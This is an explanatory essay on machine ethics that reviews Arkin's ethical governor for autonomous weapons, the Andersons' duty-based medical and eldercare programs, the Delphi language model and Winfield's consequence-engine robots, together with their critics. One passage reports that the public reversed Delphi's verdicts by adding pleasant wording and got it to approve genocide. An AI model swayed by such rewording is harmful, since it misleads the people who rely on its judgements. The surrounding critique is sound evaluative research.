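In both scenarios, the governor starts with the information that the robot has identified its target. Arkin's team called it "a major assumption of this research" that accurate target discrimination could be achieved "despite the fog of war". In *Ronald C. Arkin*, a synopsis of Arkin's 2009 book about the project, Park also notes that the design starts from a situation in which "all other necessary technologies are present".

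To allow for uncertainty, the design's perception system is supposed to label each possible target, for example as a combatant or a non-combatant, and attach a degree of certainty. People set a threshold before the mission, and the robot may attack only if the certainty exceeds it. This helps only if the degree of certainty is accurate, which is hard to achieve when civilians greatly outnumber combatants. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 civilian vehicles and 50 military ones pass through an area. A classifier wrongly labels 20 (2%) of the civilian vehicles as military and correctly labels 45 (90%) of the military ones. Nearly a third of the 65 vehicles labelled as military are then civilian, even though the classifier is right about 98% of the civilian vehicles. A good certainty measure would take the mix of traffic into account, but that mix can change overnight.

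Most of the legal requirements depend on this step. The principle of distinction requires telling combatants from civilians, and the proportionality check needs a count of the civilians nearby. The governor's procedure includes a request for friendly forces to take surrendered or wounded enemies prisoner, but something else has to recognise the surrender. If the perception system labels a bus as a troop carrier, the governor can apply every rule correctly and still approve an attack on the bus. Of the four conditions for a guarantee, the project worked on the specification and its enforcement, and assumed that the inputs were true.

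Arkin and colleagues also left a deliberate gap in enforcement by letting people override the governor. They followed the philosopher Michael Walzer's view that a commander may break the laws of war in the face of an imminent catastrophe. Two authorised people would have to confirm an override, though a single operator could always stop an attack. The system would report any override at once to lawyers in the US military and to international authorities. Arkin and colleagues wrote in the same paper that it may be wiser to leave this option out, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing".

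The team used an "exclusive or" for the override, so it reverses whatever the governor has decided. Taken literally, this means that if an operator overrides an approved attack to stop it, and the governor then changes its own decision to "do not fire", the override turns that decision into permission to fire. A working system would need separate signals for "stop" and "fire anyway". The two-person rule might catch the error, but two demonstrations are unlikely to reveal this sort of fault.

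### Would a robot behave better than a soldier?

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin wrote that he did not expect armed robots to be "perfectly ethical in the battlefield" but was convinced that they could perform more ethically than human soldiers. That standard is easier to meet than perfect obedience to the law. As evidence of how far human soldiers fall short, he cited a US Army survey of soldiers and marines deployed in Iraq, published in 2006. About 10% reported mistreating non-combatants. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and 17% thought that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. If a comrade injured or killed an innocent non-combatant, just 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines said they would report it.

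More than a quarter of those surveyed said they had received ethical training but had still faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond. Those with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants. Arkin concluded that it is unrealistic to expect ordinary people to obey the laws of war under such conditions.

Arkin gave six reasons why robots might obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. It may one day have better sensors than human eyes and ears. It can be built without the fear and anger that lead soldiers to commit crimes. It need not ignore evidence that contradicts what it expects to see, a human failing that he thought had contributed to the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the USS Vincennes in 1988. It can combine information from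 many sources faster than a person can. And a robot working alongside soldiers could record and report crimes, which might deter them.

Arkin argued that if such robots saved civilian lives, there might even be a moral duty to use them. In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the US Navy, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) adopted the same standard, that robots should do better than people. They thought it seemed low, given how often soldiers break the law, but called it "a profoundly important hurdle to clear".

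The argument about self-protection is the most convincing because it doesn't depend on any advance in perception. A soldier at a checkpoint who waits too long to identify an approaching car may die, but if a robot waits too long, the army loses equipment. However, the crew of a remotely piloted aircraft are also out of danger, so the argument supports removing people from the battlefield but not necessarily from the decision to fire. Arkin would answer that abuses happen with remote pilots too, and he cited press reports of drone crews blamed for civilian deaths in Afghanistan.

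The survey figures show that soldiers could behave better, but they do not measure how often a robot would mistake a farmer for a fighter. The project did not compare soldiers and robots in the same situations. Arkin himself listed target discrimination among the "daunting problems" that remained, along with turning international law into a form that machines can use.

Many people may also want more from a robot than he proposed. In the project's own opinion survey, 66% of respondents thought robots should meet higher ethical standards than soldiers, and 56% found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life in either open warfare or covert operations. The typical respondent was a young, educated Western man who liked robots, so these figures don't represent the general public, but they are unlikely to reflect a prejudice against the technology.

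### The case against

In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, challenged the major assumption by arguing that robots lack three things they would need to tell civilians from combatants. Their sensors can perhaps detect that something is a human being, but little more. Programmers have no usable definition of a civilian to give them, because the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. Robots also lack the common sense to work out what people are doing. He described the governor as a "back-end system" that relies entirely on information from other systems yet to be developed.

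Sharkey went too far in writing that the governor has no inference engine, because the prototype included a small logic interpreter that evaluated the constraints. This error hardly affects his main objection, since an interpreter can only work with the statements it receives.

His point about proportionality is harder to answer. He separated the easy problem of how to carry out an attack with the least harm to civilians from the hard problem of whether the military advantage justifies the attack. The governor addresses the easy problem by searching for the least harmful option, but for the hard one it looks up answers that people have already entered in the table.

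Sharkey also objected to the vocabulary. The project included a "guilt" function, a number that rises each time the system registers an ethical violation. The system relies on human input to register violations. Once the number passes a threshold, the robot is no longer allowed to fire. Sharkey compared this to a thermostat and suggested that "weapons disabler" would be a more honest name. If a care home has to install a thermostat to stop its owner from freezing the residents, he wrote, the people who required it made the ethical decision. He warned that words such as "guilt" and "humane" could persuade generals and politicians that a machine has moral judgement. He also quoted the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon and had written in a 2012 report that treating such systems as able to reason about morality "distracts from designing appropriate rules of engagement".

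Arkin answered the technical objection by saying that it was too early to give up. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he agreed that there were "profound technological challenges", including target discrimination and recognising people who can no longer fight, but saw "no fundamental scientific barriers". He expected success first in narrow situations and in wars between states, rather than in the counterinsurgency campaigns of the time, where fighters live among civilians. Machine perception has improved greatly since 2012, so Sharkey's description of sensors is dated. But recognising an object in an image doesn't establish whether the man holding it is a guard, a hunter or a fighter trying to surrender.

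Sharkey and Arkin both held that a robot can't be responsible for what it does. Sharkey concluded that it would be unclear whether to blame the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer. Arkin thought people could prevent this by explicitly accepting responsibility beforehand, and his team's software required an operator to read and acknowledge every obligation and then type their name. This identifies a person, but it doesn't settle whether it's fair to blame them for a fault in the perception software.

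In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011), the philosopher Andreas Matthias criticised the idea of a governor itself, calling the metaphor "dangerously misleading". The owner of a steam engine wants the governor to work, because an engine that runs too fast may destroy itself, but an army that is losing a battle may want its robots' ethical governor to stop restraining them. Matthias held that this clash of interests makes effective control impossible in the proposed design. He also accused Arkin of confusing laws, rules of engagement and morality, and of leaving out conscience and dissent.

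Matthias gave examples in an interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden* (roughly, "We would have to be talking about an alternative universe"). He said that rules of engagement for Kosovo that Arkin cites protect civilian objects in one place, but in another make any enemy aircraft in enemy airspace a legitimate target, which would seem to include airliners. The governor would handle this contradiction quite well, because it checks prohibitions before obligations and so would spare any airliner it recognised as civilian. The example better supports Matthias's other claim, that rules the military writes for its own use are a poor substitute for morality.

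Matthias's strongest point in the interview is that soldiers can refuse orders that a robot programmed by their government would carry out. Some German soldiers disobeyed orders under the Nazis, and some soldiers refused to fire on crowds during the Arab Spring. Arkin does not seem to have replied to Matthias's paper, but he and his colleagues had already considered whether a robot should refuse an unethical order, and answered "an unequivocal yes". Their robot would refuse an order only if it broke the robot's constraints, though, and the government that gives the orders also controls the constraints. Matthias wanted independent people to design the ethical software and the public to be able to inspect it, but he did not expect any army to agree.

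Human Rights Watch went furthest, calling in its November 2012 report *Losing Humanity* for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before anyone deployed them. The report raised the problems of distinction, proportionality and accountability, and stressed that robots have no compassion. In one of its examples, a frightened mother runs after her children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A person would probably understand the scene, but a robot might detect two armed people and someone running towards it.

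Arkin called a ban premature. He pointed out that Human Rights Watch had itself argued for a moral duty to use precision-guided weapons in cities, because they spare civilians, and said that the same argument might one day apply to robots. He added that existing law already forbids using such systems until they can demonstrate adequate distinction and proportionality. He supported a moratorium, and said that he would not oppose a ban if international society wanted one. He made "no claim" that his research offered a "fieldable solution", and described it as "baby-steps".

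Arkin and Human Rights Watch agreed that nobody should deploy these weapons yet, but disagreed about whether to leave the possibility open. That depends partly on whether the war crimes robots would avoid because they lack anger outnumber the killings soldiers avoid out of mercy, and neither side could settle this. Some critics have since moved part of the way towards Arkin. The philosopher Robert Sparrow had earlier argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what such weapons do. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), he conceded that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted domains is stronger than critics had usually admitted, though he still thought there was something ethically wrong with it.

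### From governor to scorecard

No armed force is known to have adopted the governor. In a paper for the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA, 2017), Arkin described the field of ethical autonomy as basic research and thought that use on the battlefield was "likely a decade or two away". By then his laboratory had also designed a governor for a small humanoid robot meant for people with early-stage Parkinson's disease and their carers. When the relationship between them becomes strained, the robot intervenes as an occupational therapist would, using rules taken from occupational therapy manuals. A mistaken intervention might only annoy the two people, so this is a much better setting for measuring how often a governor is wrong.

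A group at the US Naval Postgraduate School took up a related idea, using constraints to keep an uncrewed underwater vehicle out of forbidden areas during a search, and tested them in that setting. A later section covers researchers in Britain who have used formal verification to check ethical components of this general kind.

Arkin returned to weapons with funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its ASIMOV programme, short for Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values, aims to develop benchmarks that measure how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, proposes a score for this purpose. Two of the four authors work for the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. A score of 0 means the proposed use of a weapon is illegal, 1 means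 it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers mark improvements on that minimum. Letters can be added for doing more than the law requires, such as taking extra care to reduce harm to civilians.

The scores are based on a tree of claims, similar to a safety case. The top claim is that the weapon acts ethically. "We cannot prove this directly", Arkin and colleagues write, so they divide it into smaller claims until they reach ones that evidence can support. The evidence comes from design documents and from simulating many variants of a mission. Their worked example is the convoy from 2009, with its hospital, apartment building and taxi. They plan to collect data on how well the weapon senses its targets, which the earlier demonstrations took as given. The paper describes the method but reports no scores for any weapon.

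The governor was meant to ensure that no unethical attack got through, but the aim now is to use scores to give commanders "justified confidence" that a weapon will comply. This weaker claim is easier to defend, and its error can be measured. It also leaves the military to decide what score is good enough.

US policy has not made the use of autonomous weapons depend on an ethical governor. The Pentagon issued its directive on these weapons in November 2012, and Arkin welcomed it as "tantamount to a quasi-moratorium". The January 2023 revision does not ban them, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also approve certain types before development and again before use.

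Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but no treaty specifically on these weapons is in force. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the convention's review conference in 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block the result.

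## What does agreement with ethicists or the public show about a machine's ethics?

Arkin's team could take its rules from the laws of war, but nobody has written a comparable code for a robot that reminds people to take their pills. Without one, researchers can collect verdicts on particular cases from people with good judgement and build a machine that agrees with them. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, have done this since 2005 using verdicts from ethicists. Delphi, a language model from 2021, was trained on verdicts from members of the public instead. In both cases the main evidence is a rate of agreement, which is easy to measure but can easily be given too much weight.

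### Duties as numbers

The Andersons began with the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm, and that a stronger duty can override any of them. The Andersons' *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* gives an example in which you have promised to clean your elderly parents' gutters today, but a friend you owe a favour needs a lift because their car has broken down. Ross left such conflicts to intuition. The Andersons thought relying on intuition was useless to a machine and risky for people, who tend to decide that the duty they prefer is the strongest.

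Their early program W.D., named after Ross, gave each duty a weight and added up the results. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes its successor, MedEthEx, which advises on a single dilemma. A patient has refused a treatment, and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Each option gets a score from −2 (serious violation) to +2 (fullest satisfaction) on each of three duties: preventing harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. The program learned from four cases, with the scores below in that order.

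| The patient refuses | Try again | Accept | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| a life-saving antibiotic, because of long-standing religious beliefs | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | accept |
| a medicine that only eases symptoms, because of false rumours | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | accept |
| chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, having decided against all the evidence that there is no cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | try again |
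| simple surgery to remove a large facial growth, probably because of depression | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | try again |

No set of positive weights can give all these answers. Let the weights be *H* for preventing harm, *G* for doing good and *A* for autonomy. Accepting the refusal of the antibiotic is right only if 3*A* > 4*H* + 4*G*. Trying again in the chemotherapy case is right only if 2*H* + 2*G* > 2*A*, so 4*H* + 4*G* > 4*A*. Together these require 3*A* > 4*A*, which is impossible because *A* is positive. The ethicists' verdicts make a fully autonomous refusal decisive, which a weighted sum can't express.

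MedEthEx therefore uses inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from examples. For each case, the program calculates the better option's lead on each duty by subtracting the worse option's score. Accepting the refusal of the antibiotic has leads of −4, −4 and +3 on the three duties. Swapping the two options turns each right answer into a wrong one, so four cases yield eight examples. The program starts with a rule that makes every option preferable to every other. It then raises the minimum lead on each duty until the rule no longer covers any wrong answer. If this also excludes a right answer, the program adds another clause to cover it.

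The result has four clauses. One option is preferable to another if its leads satisfy any of them:

1. autonomy at least 3
2. preventing harm at least −1, doing good at least −3 and autonomy at least −1
3. preventing harm at least 1 and autonomy at least −2
4. doing good at least 3 and autonomy at least −2

Under this principle, a health worker should challenge a refusal that isn't fully autonomous if accepting it would allow any harm or deprive the patient of a great deal of good. The Andersons believed nobody had stated the principle explicitly before, and saw it as a contribution to ethics as well as computing.

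The dilemma has only 18 possible combinations of scores, and the program gave the right answers for the 14 it had not seen. This is less impressive than it sounds, because half of the 18 are fully autonomous refusals, which the health worker should always accept. The antibiotic case alone is therefore enough to decide eight of the 14. An ethicist could also have judged all 18 in an afternoon, and a designer could have stored the answers in a table. The great advantage of having so few combinations is that people can check them all.

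The right answers came from a 1989 book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist, whose views, according to Anderson and colleagues, "reflect a general consensus". The team also designed the scale and drew the training cases from the same dilemma. A health worker using the program still has to judge, with the help of on-screen questions, whether a refusal is fully autonomous, which is often the hardest part of a real case.

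### When should the robot tell the doctor?

The Andersons then put their principle into Nao, a small humanoid robot made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics. *Robot Be Good* (Anderson and Anderson, 2010) describes how they programmed it to bring patients their medication, remind them to take it and email a doctor if they don't. They wrote that, to their knowledge, it was "the first robot to rely on an ethical principle to determine its actions", and they called the results preliminary.

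The doctor enters five things: when the dose is due, how much harm missing it could do, how long that harm would take to develop, how much good the dose could do and how long before that good is lost. The scores change as time passes. The robot notifies the doctor when its principle makes doing so preferable to staying silent.

We can apply the four clauses above to an invented case. A dose is due at noon, and the patient ignores the reminders. Missing the dose would do considerable harm (level 2) after eight hours and lose some benefit (level 1) after two. For simplicity, we assume that both levels rise evenly and that the robot ignores fractions. Notifying the doctor corresponds to "try again".

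| Time | Notify | Stay silent | Lead of notifying | Clause satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pm | 0, 0, −1 | 0, 0, +1 | 0, 0, −2 | none |
| 3 pm | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | 0, +2, −2 | none |
| 4 pm | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | +2, +2, −2 | 3 |

The robot emails the doctor at 4 pm. At 3 pm the scores match those of the patient who believed the rumours, and at 4 pm they match those of the patient who refused chemotherapy, so the robot follows the ethicists' verdicts exactly. However, if the doctor had put the possible harm at level 1, the robot would have sent the email at 8 pm. Whether the robot behaves ethically therefore also depends on the quality of the doctor's five entries.

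None of those entries concerns the patient's reasons. Under the principle in *Robot Be Good*, the robot challenges a refusal whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would seriously damage the patient's welfare. The principle drops the 2006 condition that the refusal must not be fully autonomous. MedEthEx would advise a health worker to respect the religious patient's refusal of the antibiotic, but the robot as described would report it. An email to a doctor is a mild intervention that many patients would want, but this policy differs from the one the ethicists' verdicts supported.

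A later version chooses among six actions: charging its battery, reminding the patient, looking for tasks, engaging with the patient, warning a patient who does not comply and notifying an overseer. It scores each action on seven duties, which include staying ready for use and keeping commitments. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, show the design as a loop in which the robot uses its perceptions to fill a table of scores for the possible actions, then applies the principle to pick the ethically preferable one. Their fullest account, *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (online 2018, print 2019), covers a simulated and a real robot and claims that such principles "help ensure ethical behavior".

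Dennis and Fisher (2018) reviewed this work and several other ethical machines in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*. They observed that the case studies either used very simple methods to derive ethical information from evidence or received that information in a suitable form from an outside source. They also found it unclear what should count as an ethical feature, since the eldercare robot's features include both "readiness", which is mostly about battery charge, and the abstract "good".

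### Twenty-eight questions for five ethicists

The Andersons also wanted to find principles in other areas. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) presents a program that starts with no fixed list of duties and builds one in dialogue with an ethicist. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the program reports a contradiction. The ethicist then has to name another feature that distinguishes the cases or use a wider scale for an existing feature. This is a useful discipline for the ethicist, and it also means that the finished principle reproduces every verdict the program learned from.

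One example is a car that can take control from its driver. The program learned from six cases, including one where the car should take control because the driver drifts out of the lane for no visible reason, and one where it should not because the driver is speeding towards a hospital with a passenger. The resulting rule has five clauses. One makes an action preferable solely because it does better at keeping the car in its lane, and another solely because it does better at preventing imminent harm to people.

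This rule fits all six cases but contradicts itself on others. Suppose a child runs into the road and the driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a collision. The car could take control and steer back. Taking control scores +1 for staying in the lane and −2 for preventing harm, while leaving the driver alone scores −1 and +2. Taking control is therefore preferable under the clause on lanes, but leaving the driver alone is preferable under the clause on harm. A car that used the rule to rank its options might choose whichever it compared first. Adding this case would probably fix the fault, but someone would have to think of it first. Anderson and Anderson acknowledged that so few cases could not cover everything and that more would refine the rule.

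To evaluate the principles, the Andersons devised an ethical Turing test, which scores a machine by how often its judgements match those of ethicists. They adapted it from a test that Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed in 2000. In the earlier test, a judge compares descriptions of what a human and a machine did and tries to pick the less moral one. The machine passes if the judge does not pick it significantly more often than the human. Allen and his colleagues saw that ordinary human behaviour is a low standard, and the Andersons raised the standard by using trained ethicists.

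Anderson and Anderson's test had 28 multiple-choice questions on medication reminders, refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists, one of whom worked on the project, agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers (88%), which Anderson and Anderson called "a promising result". Their abstract makes the stronger claim that the test "verified" the principles, though in a much weaker sense than in formal verification.

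Of the 28 questions, 17 were cases the program had learned from. It was bound to repeat the verdicts on those, so they test whether other ethicists agree with the project's ethicist, not how the program handles new cases. The project's ethicist also answered the questions and agreed with the program every time. Without those answers, the agreement rate falls to 95 out of 112, or 85%.

The Andersons also reported that a majority of the ethicists agreed with the program on every question, and they took this as a sign of consensus. This is less convincing because on six of the 28 questions the majority depended on the project's own ethicist, who never disagreed with the program. The four outside ethicists were split two against two on those six. The 17 disagreements were spread over 11 questions, with no more than two on any question, so six questions must have had two disagreements each and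 five must have had one.

The ethicists disagreed most about refused treatment, the dilemma on which the Andersons had earlier assumed bioethicists agreed. The Andersons suggested that people would be unlikely to leave such a sensitive decision to a machine, and that agreement was clearer in the other three areas. They also thought rewording the questions to bring out the ethical features would raise the score. It probably would, but it would also make the test easier, because a robot has to find those features for itself.

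The Andersons argued that machines should not make decisions where ethicists have reached no consensus. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, objected that not acting is also a moral choice, and that it gives up whatever benefits the machine could have brought. The objection is strong for a robot already on the ward, because not reporting a missed dose is itself a decision. It is weaker against the Andersons' broader advice to limit where people use such machines.

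In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (2015), the Andersons wrote that it was "paramount" to demonstrate that machines "will not violate the rights of human beings". As evidence, they offered the same test with the same five ethicists. Their stated claim, that the method would "help ensure" ethical behaviour, is much easier to defend.

### Asking the crowd

Ethicists are few and their time is expensive. In 2005, Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki of Hokkaido University proposed searching the web for what people consider acceptable and using statistics to derive the answers, as the Andersons noted in *Robot Be Good*. In 2021, a team at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington tried something similar with a language model and far more data.

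Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained *Delphi* on 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations, most of them from crowd workers. Delphi had no list of duties, and nobody had to turn a situation into numbers. It answered free-form questions with short verdicts such as "it's wrong" or "it's okay". People who checked its answers on situations held back from training accepted 92.1% of them, compared with 52.3% for GPT-3, a general language model without this training.

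Soon after the team put Delphi online in October 2021, the public found that it rated genocide as acceptable if it made everybody happy, and being a white man as more morally acceptable than being a black woman. Adding a few pleasant words to the description of a terrible action could reverse the verdict. The team updated the model to guard against racist and sexist statements. Such a patch fixes the faults people have reported, but it is hard to know how many similar ones remain.

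In *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), Talat, Blix and colleagues objected that a model averaging crowd workers' judgements can at best describe opinions, but Delphi presented its output as verdicts about right and wrong. They also argued that the average hides disagreement and favours the views of whoever did the labelling.

Delphi's creators replied that they had meant to describe people's judgements, not to provide a moral authority, and they warned visitors to the website not to use the answers as advice. They also argued that AI systems already affect people in morally important ways, so failing to teach them human norms has its own dangers. Both sides have a point, because a system that recognises most everyday wrongs could be a useful filter, but nobody should assume an action is acceptable just because the system approves it.

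The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), is worded more carefully. It describes Delphi as a system trained to predict the moral judgements of US participants, and it reports limited cultural awareness and pervasive biases. Delphi's creators promised accuracy but never offered a guarantee, so the genocide answer did not break a promise. It does show that high average accuracy reveals little about a system's worst answers.

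### From a sample to a robot

Suppose a machine answers *n* questions and gets all of them right. If its true error rate is *e*, the chance of this is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. We can rule out, with 95% confidence, any error rate that makes this chance smaller than 5%. The highest remaining rate is about 3/*n*.

| Correct answers, with no errors | Error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 11 | 24% |
| 28 | 10% |
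| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The ethical Turing test included 11 questions that the program had not learned from. If we count the majority's answer as correct, the program got all 11 right, but it could still be wrong in almost one new case out of four. Five people answered the same 28 questions, so their 140 answers are not 140 separate cases and do not reduce this uncertainty. A robot looking after 50 residents who each take four doses a day would make 200 decisions daily. With an error rate of 1%, it would get two of them wrong every day, and even 300 perfect answers could not rule out that error rate.

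The calculation also assumes that the test cases are a random sample of those the machine will face. The Andersons selected theirs, and had no shared benchmark to use instead. Delphi's test set was large enough to measure its error rate precisely, at about one in thirteen, but only for situations like those in the data. The people who typed in questions about genocide were looking for failures, and their questions were very different from those in the test set, so adding more test questions of the same kind would not have revealed what they found.

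Even perfect agreement on a fair sample of cases would show only that the machine judges descriptions of situations as people do. A robot might judge every written case correctly but fail to notice that a patient has already taken the pill. It might also give the right answer for a bad reason, and then fail in any case where that reason leads to the wrong answer.

Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz developed the last of these points in *Against the moral Turing test* (2016). They argued that a test based on imitation is open to deception, can reward inadequate reasoning and can set too low a standard, since a machine might be able to do better than the people it imitates. They wanted verification instead, meaning the design of transparent and accountable reasoning that reliably indicates how the system will perform. The Andersons' programs partly meet this demand, because a user can trace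 each decision to a clause and each clause to the cases behind it, whereas Delphi gives no such account of its judgements.

### Testing the reasons

Language models have since become very good at the kind of test that Arnold and Scheutz distrusted. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), asked 299 American adults to compare moral evaluations written by people with ones written by GPT-4. Without knowing which were which, the participants rated GPT-4's as better. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), found that Americans rated advice from GPT-4o slightly higher than advice from the *New York Times* ethics columnist. Both studies measure how good the responses seem to readers, and fluent writing probably helps.

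In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder reworded dilemmas without changing the choice, to see what the models' answers depended on. Most of the models they tested leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could change depending on whether the question was about doing something or refraining from it. This is a milder form of the fault that the public found in Delphi, and a test that asks each question in only one way will miss it.

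The study closest to the Andersons' problem is *Discerning What Matters* (2025), by Kilov, Hendy and colleagues. They criticised most tests for using scenarios in which the morally relevant features are obvious, and for scoring only the verdict. Their method also scores whether a model identifies the relevant features, weighs them, gives reasons and recognises when it needs more information. On standard scenarios, six leading language models generally did better than people without training in philosophy. On new scenarios that buried the relevant features among irrelevant details, several of the models did significantly worse than such people.

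In MedEthEx and GenEth, people did this part of the work before the program started, by deciding which features mattered and scoring them. Models released since then may well handle buried details better, but the result is a good reason to test that ability separately.

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind draw a similar distinction between moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, and moral competence, which is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. A model may answer a famous dilemma by repeating what was in the thousands of discussions of it in its training data, so they want tests that use unfamiliar cases and tests that make small changes to a case, some of which should alter the answer and some of which should not. They also note that reasonable people and cultures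 disagree on many moral questions, so a single answer key will often be the wrong standard.

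## What happened when ethical robots were tested in the laboratory?

At the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in England, the roboticist Alan Winfield and his colleagues Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu tested how a robot acted, rather than scoring answers to written questions as the ethical Turing test and its successors do. In 2014 they reported experiments in which a small robot had to stop another robot, standing in for a human, from driving into a hole. The rescuing robot chose its actions with a consequence engine, which first tries them out in simulation.

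### The consequence engine

Winfield started from a thought experiment in which a robot and a person are both heading for a hole that the person hasn't seen. A robot that considers only its own safety should stand still or turn left. If it can also predict what will happen to the person, it has a reason to turn right, into the person's path.

The prediction comes from a simulator running inside the robot. It contains a model of the world, models of the robot and of others nearby, and an exact copy of the robot's own control program. In his 2025 talk, Winfield said that the engine can typically work through 30 possible actions every half second. It scores each outcome for the robot and for the human, from 0 (completely safe) to 10 (very dangerous). Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015), in *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, gave these scores for the thought experiment:

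| Robot's action | Robot's score | Human's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ahead left | 0 | 10 | human falls into the hole |
| straight ahead | 10 | 10 | both fall into the hole |
| ahead right | 4 | 4 | robot collides with the human |
| stand still | 0 | 10 | human falls into the hole |

The robot chooses by a single if-then rule. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action that is least unsafe for the human. Here the human's scores differ and the lowest is 4, so the robot turns right and accepts a slow collision.

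Winfield thought the rule matched Asimov's First Law remarkably well, because the robot does not let a human come to harm through inaction. The rule fits the law's ban on injuring a human less closely, since the robot will bump into someone to prevent something worse. In Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), he called the robot "minimally ethical" and said his team did not claim it was "ethical in any formal sense" that an ethicist might accept.

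In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), he called the robot an "ethical zombie" because its rules compel it to act as it does and it can't justify its decisions afterwards. The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper had told him that the robot takes into account one kind of moral consideration, the consequences of an action. She distinguished this from the much stronger claim that it can choose the right action all things considered.

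### One human, then two

The first experiments used e-pucks, wheeled robots about the size of an ice hockey puck. The hole was a marked square on the floor, and the team gave the ethical robot its location. A second e-puck, playing the human, could not detect the hole and drove straight towards it. The ethical robot set off for its own destination, then left its path to intercept the other robot, and the rescue succeeded in every run. It worked because the robot playing the human had ordinary collision avoidance, which made it turn away from the approaching robot and so from the hole.

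The team felt their paper needed more, so they added a second proxy human, also heading for the hole. They arranged the start so that the ethical robot would notice both at about the same time. They gave it no rule about whom to save, partly because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should write such a rule. In 33 runs, Robohub reports, the robot saved one proxy 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times, a total of 22 rescues out of a possible 66.

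The robot had time to save at least one proxy. In the videos, it started towards one, noticed the other almost immediately and turned round. Winfield called this dithering.

The robot can switch between rescues because its engine makes a fresh decision every half second and keeps no record of the last one. Winfield and colleagues described the robot as "memoryless". When two proxies are in nearly equal danger, a small change in anyone's position can alter which rescue scores better. Suppose, using invented numbers, that both proxies will reach the hole in five seconds, and that the robot needs four seconds to head off either of them, in opposite directions. If it goes straight to one, it saves that one with a second to spare. If it goes one way for a second and then comes back, it has only three seconds left, which is too little time to save either.

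The lack of memory is probably only part of the explanation. Even without a memory, a robot that predicted perfectly would not turn back in this example, because after the first second it can reach only the proxy it is approaching. Such a robot would never lose both proxies by switching between them, so the 14 failures suggest that the real engine also made wrong predictions about what the robot could still achieve.

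The fault had no effect with one proxy, because there was only one rescue to choose and the engine chose it again every half second. It was present throughout the successful runs, but repeating them a thousand times would have increased everyone's confidence without revealing it.

The failure also had little to do with the moral question of whom to save, which the team had left to ethicists. The robot would probably have saved someone in most runs if it had tossed a coin and stuck to the result. Winfield and colleagues considered having the robot remember its first decision and stick to it, but they dismissed this as "just as bad" and gave no results for it. It would be a poor policy if the first person stopped in time while the second walked on, but in these runs it would almost certainly have done better than the robot did.

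### Humanoid robots and a different mistake

Dieter Vanderelst, also at Bristol, designed the next experiments. They used two Nao humanoids, the same model that Anderson and Anderson had programmed to bring medication. In *An architecture for ethical robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) put the consequence engine's functions into a separate "Ethical Layer" that checks what the robot's ordinary controller proposes. The layer resembles Arkin's governor but simulates outcomes instead of evaluating constraints. It can also send the robot somewhere the controller had not proposed.

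The layer calculates how safe each robot will be from its predicted final distance *d* from the danger, in metres:

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

This gives a safety value of about 0.08 at the danger itself, 0.5 at 25 cm and 0.92 at 50 cm. The robot takes its own safety into account only when the human has given no order and is out of danger. The human counts as out of danger when their safety value is above 0.75, which corresponds to a distance of more than about 36 cm.

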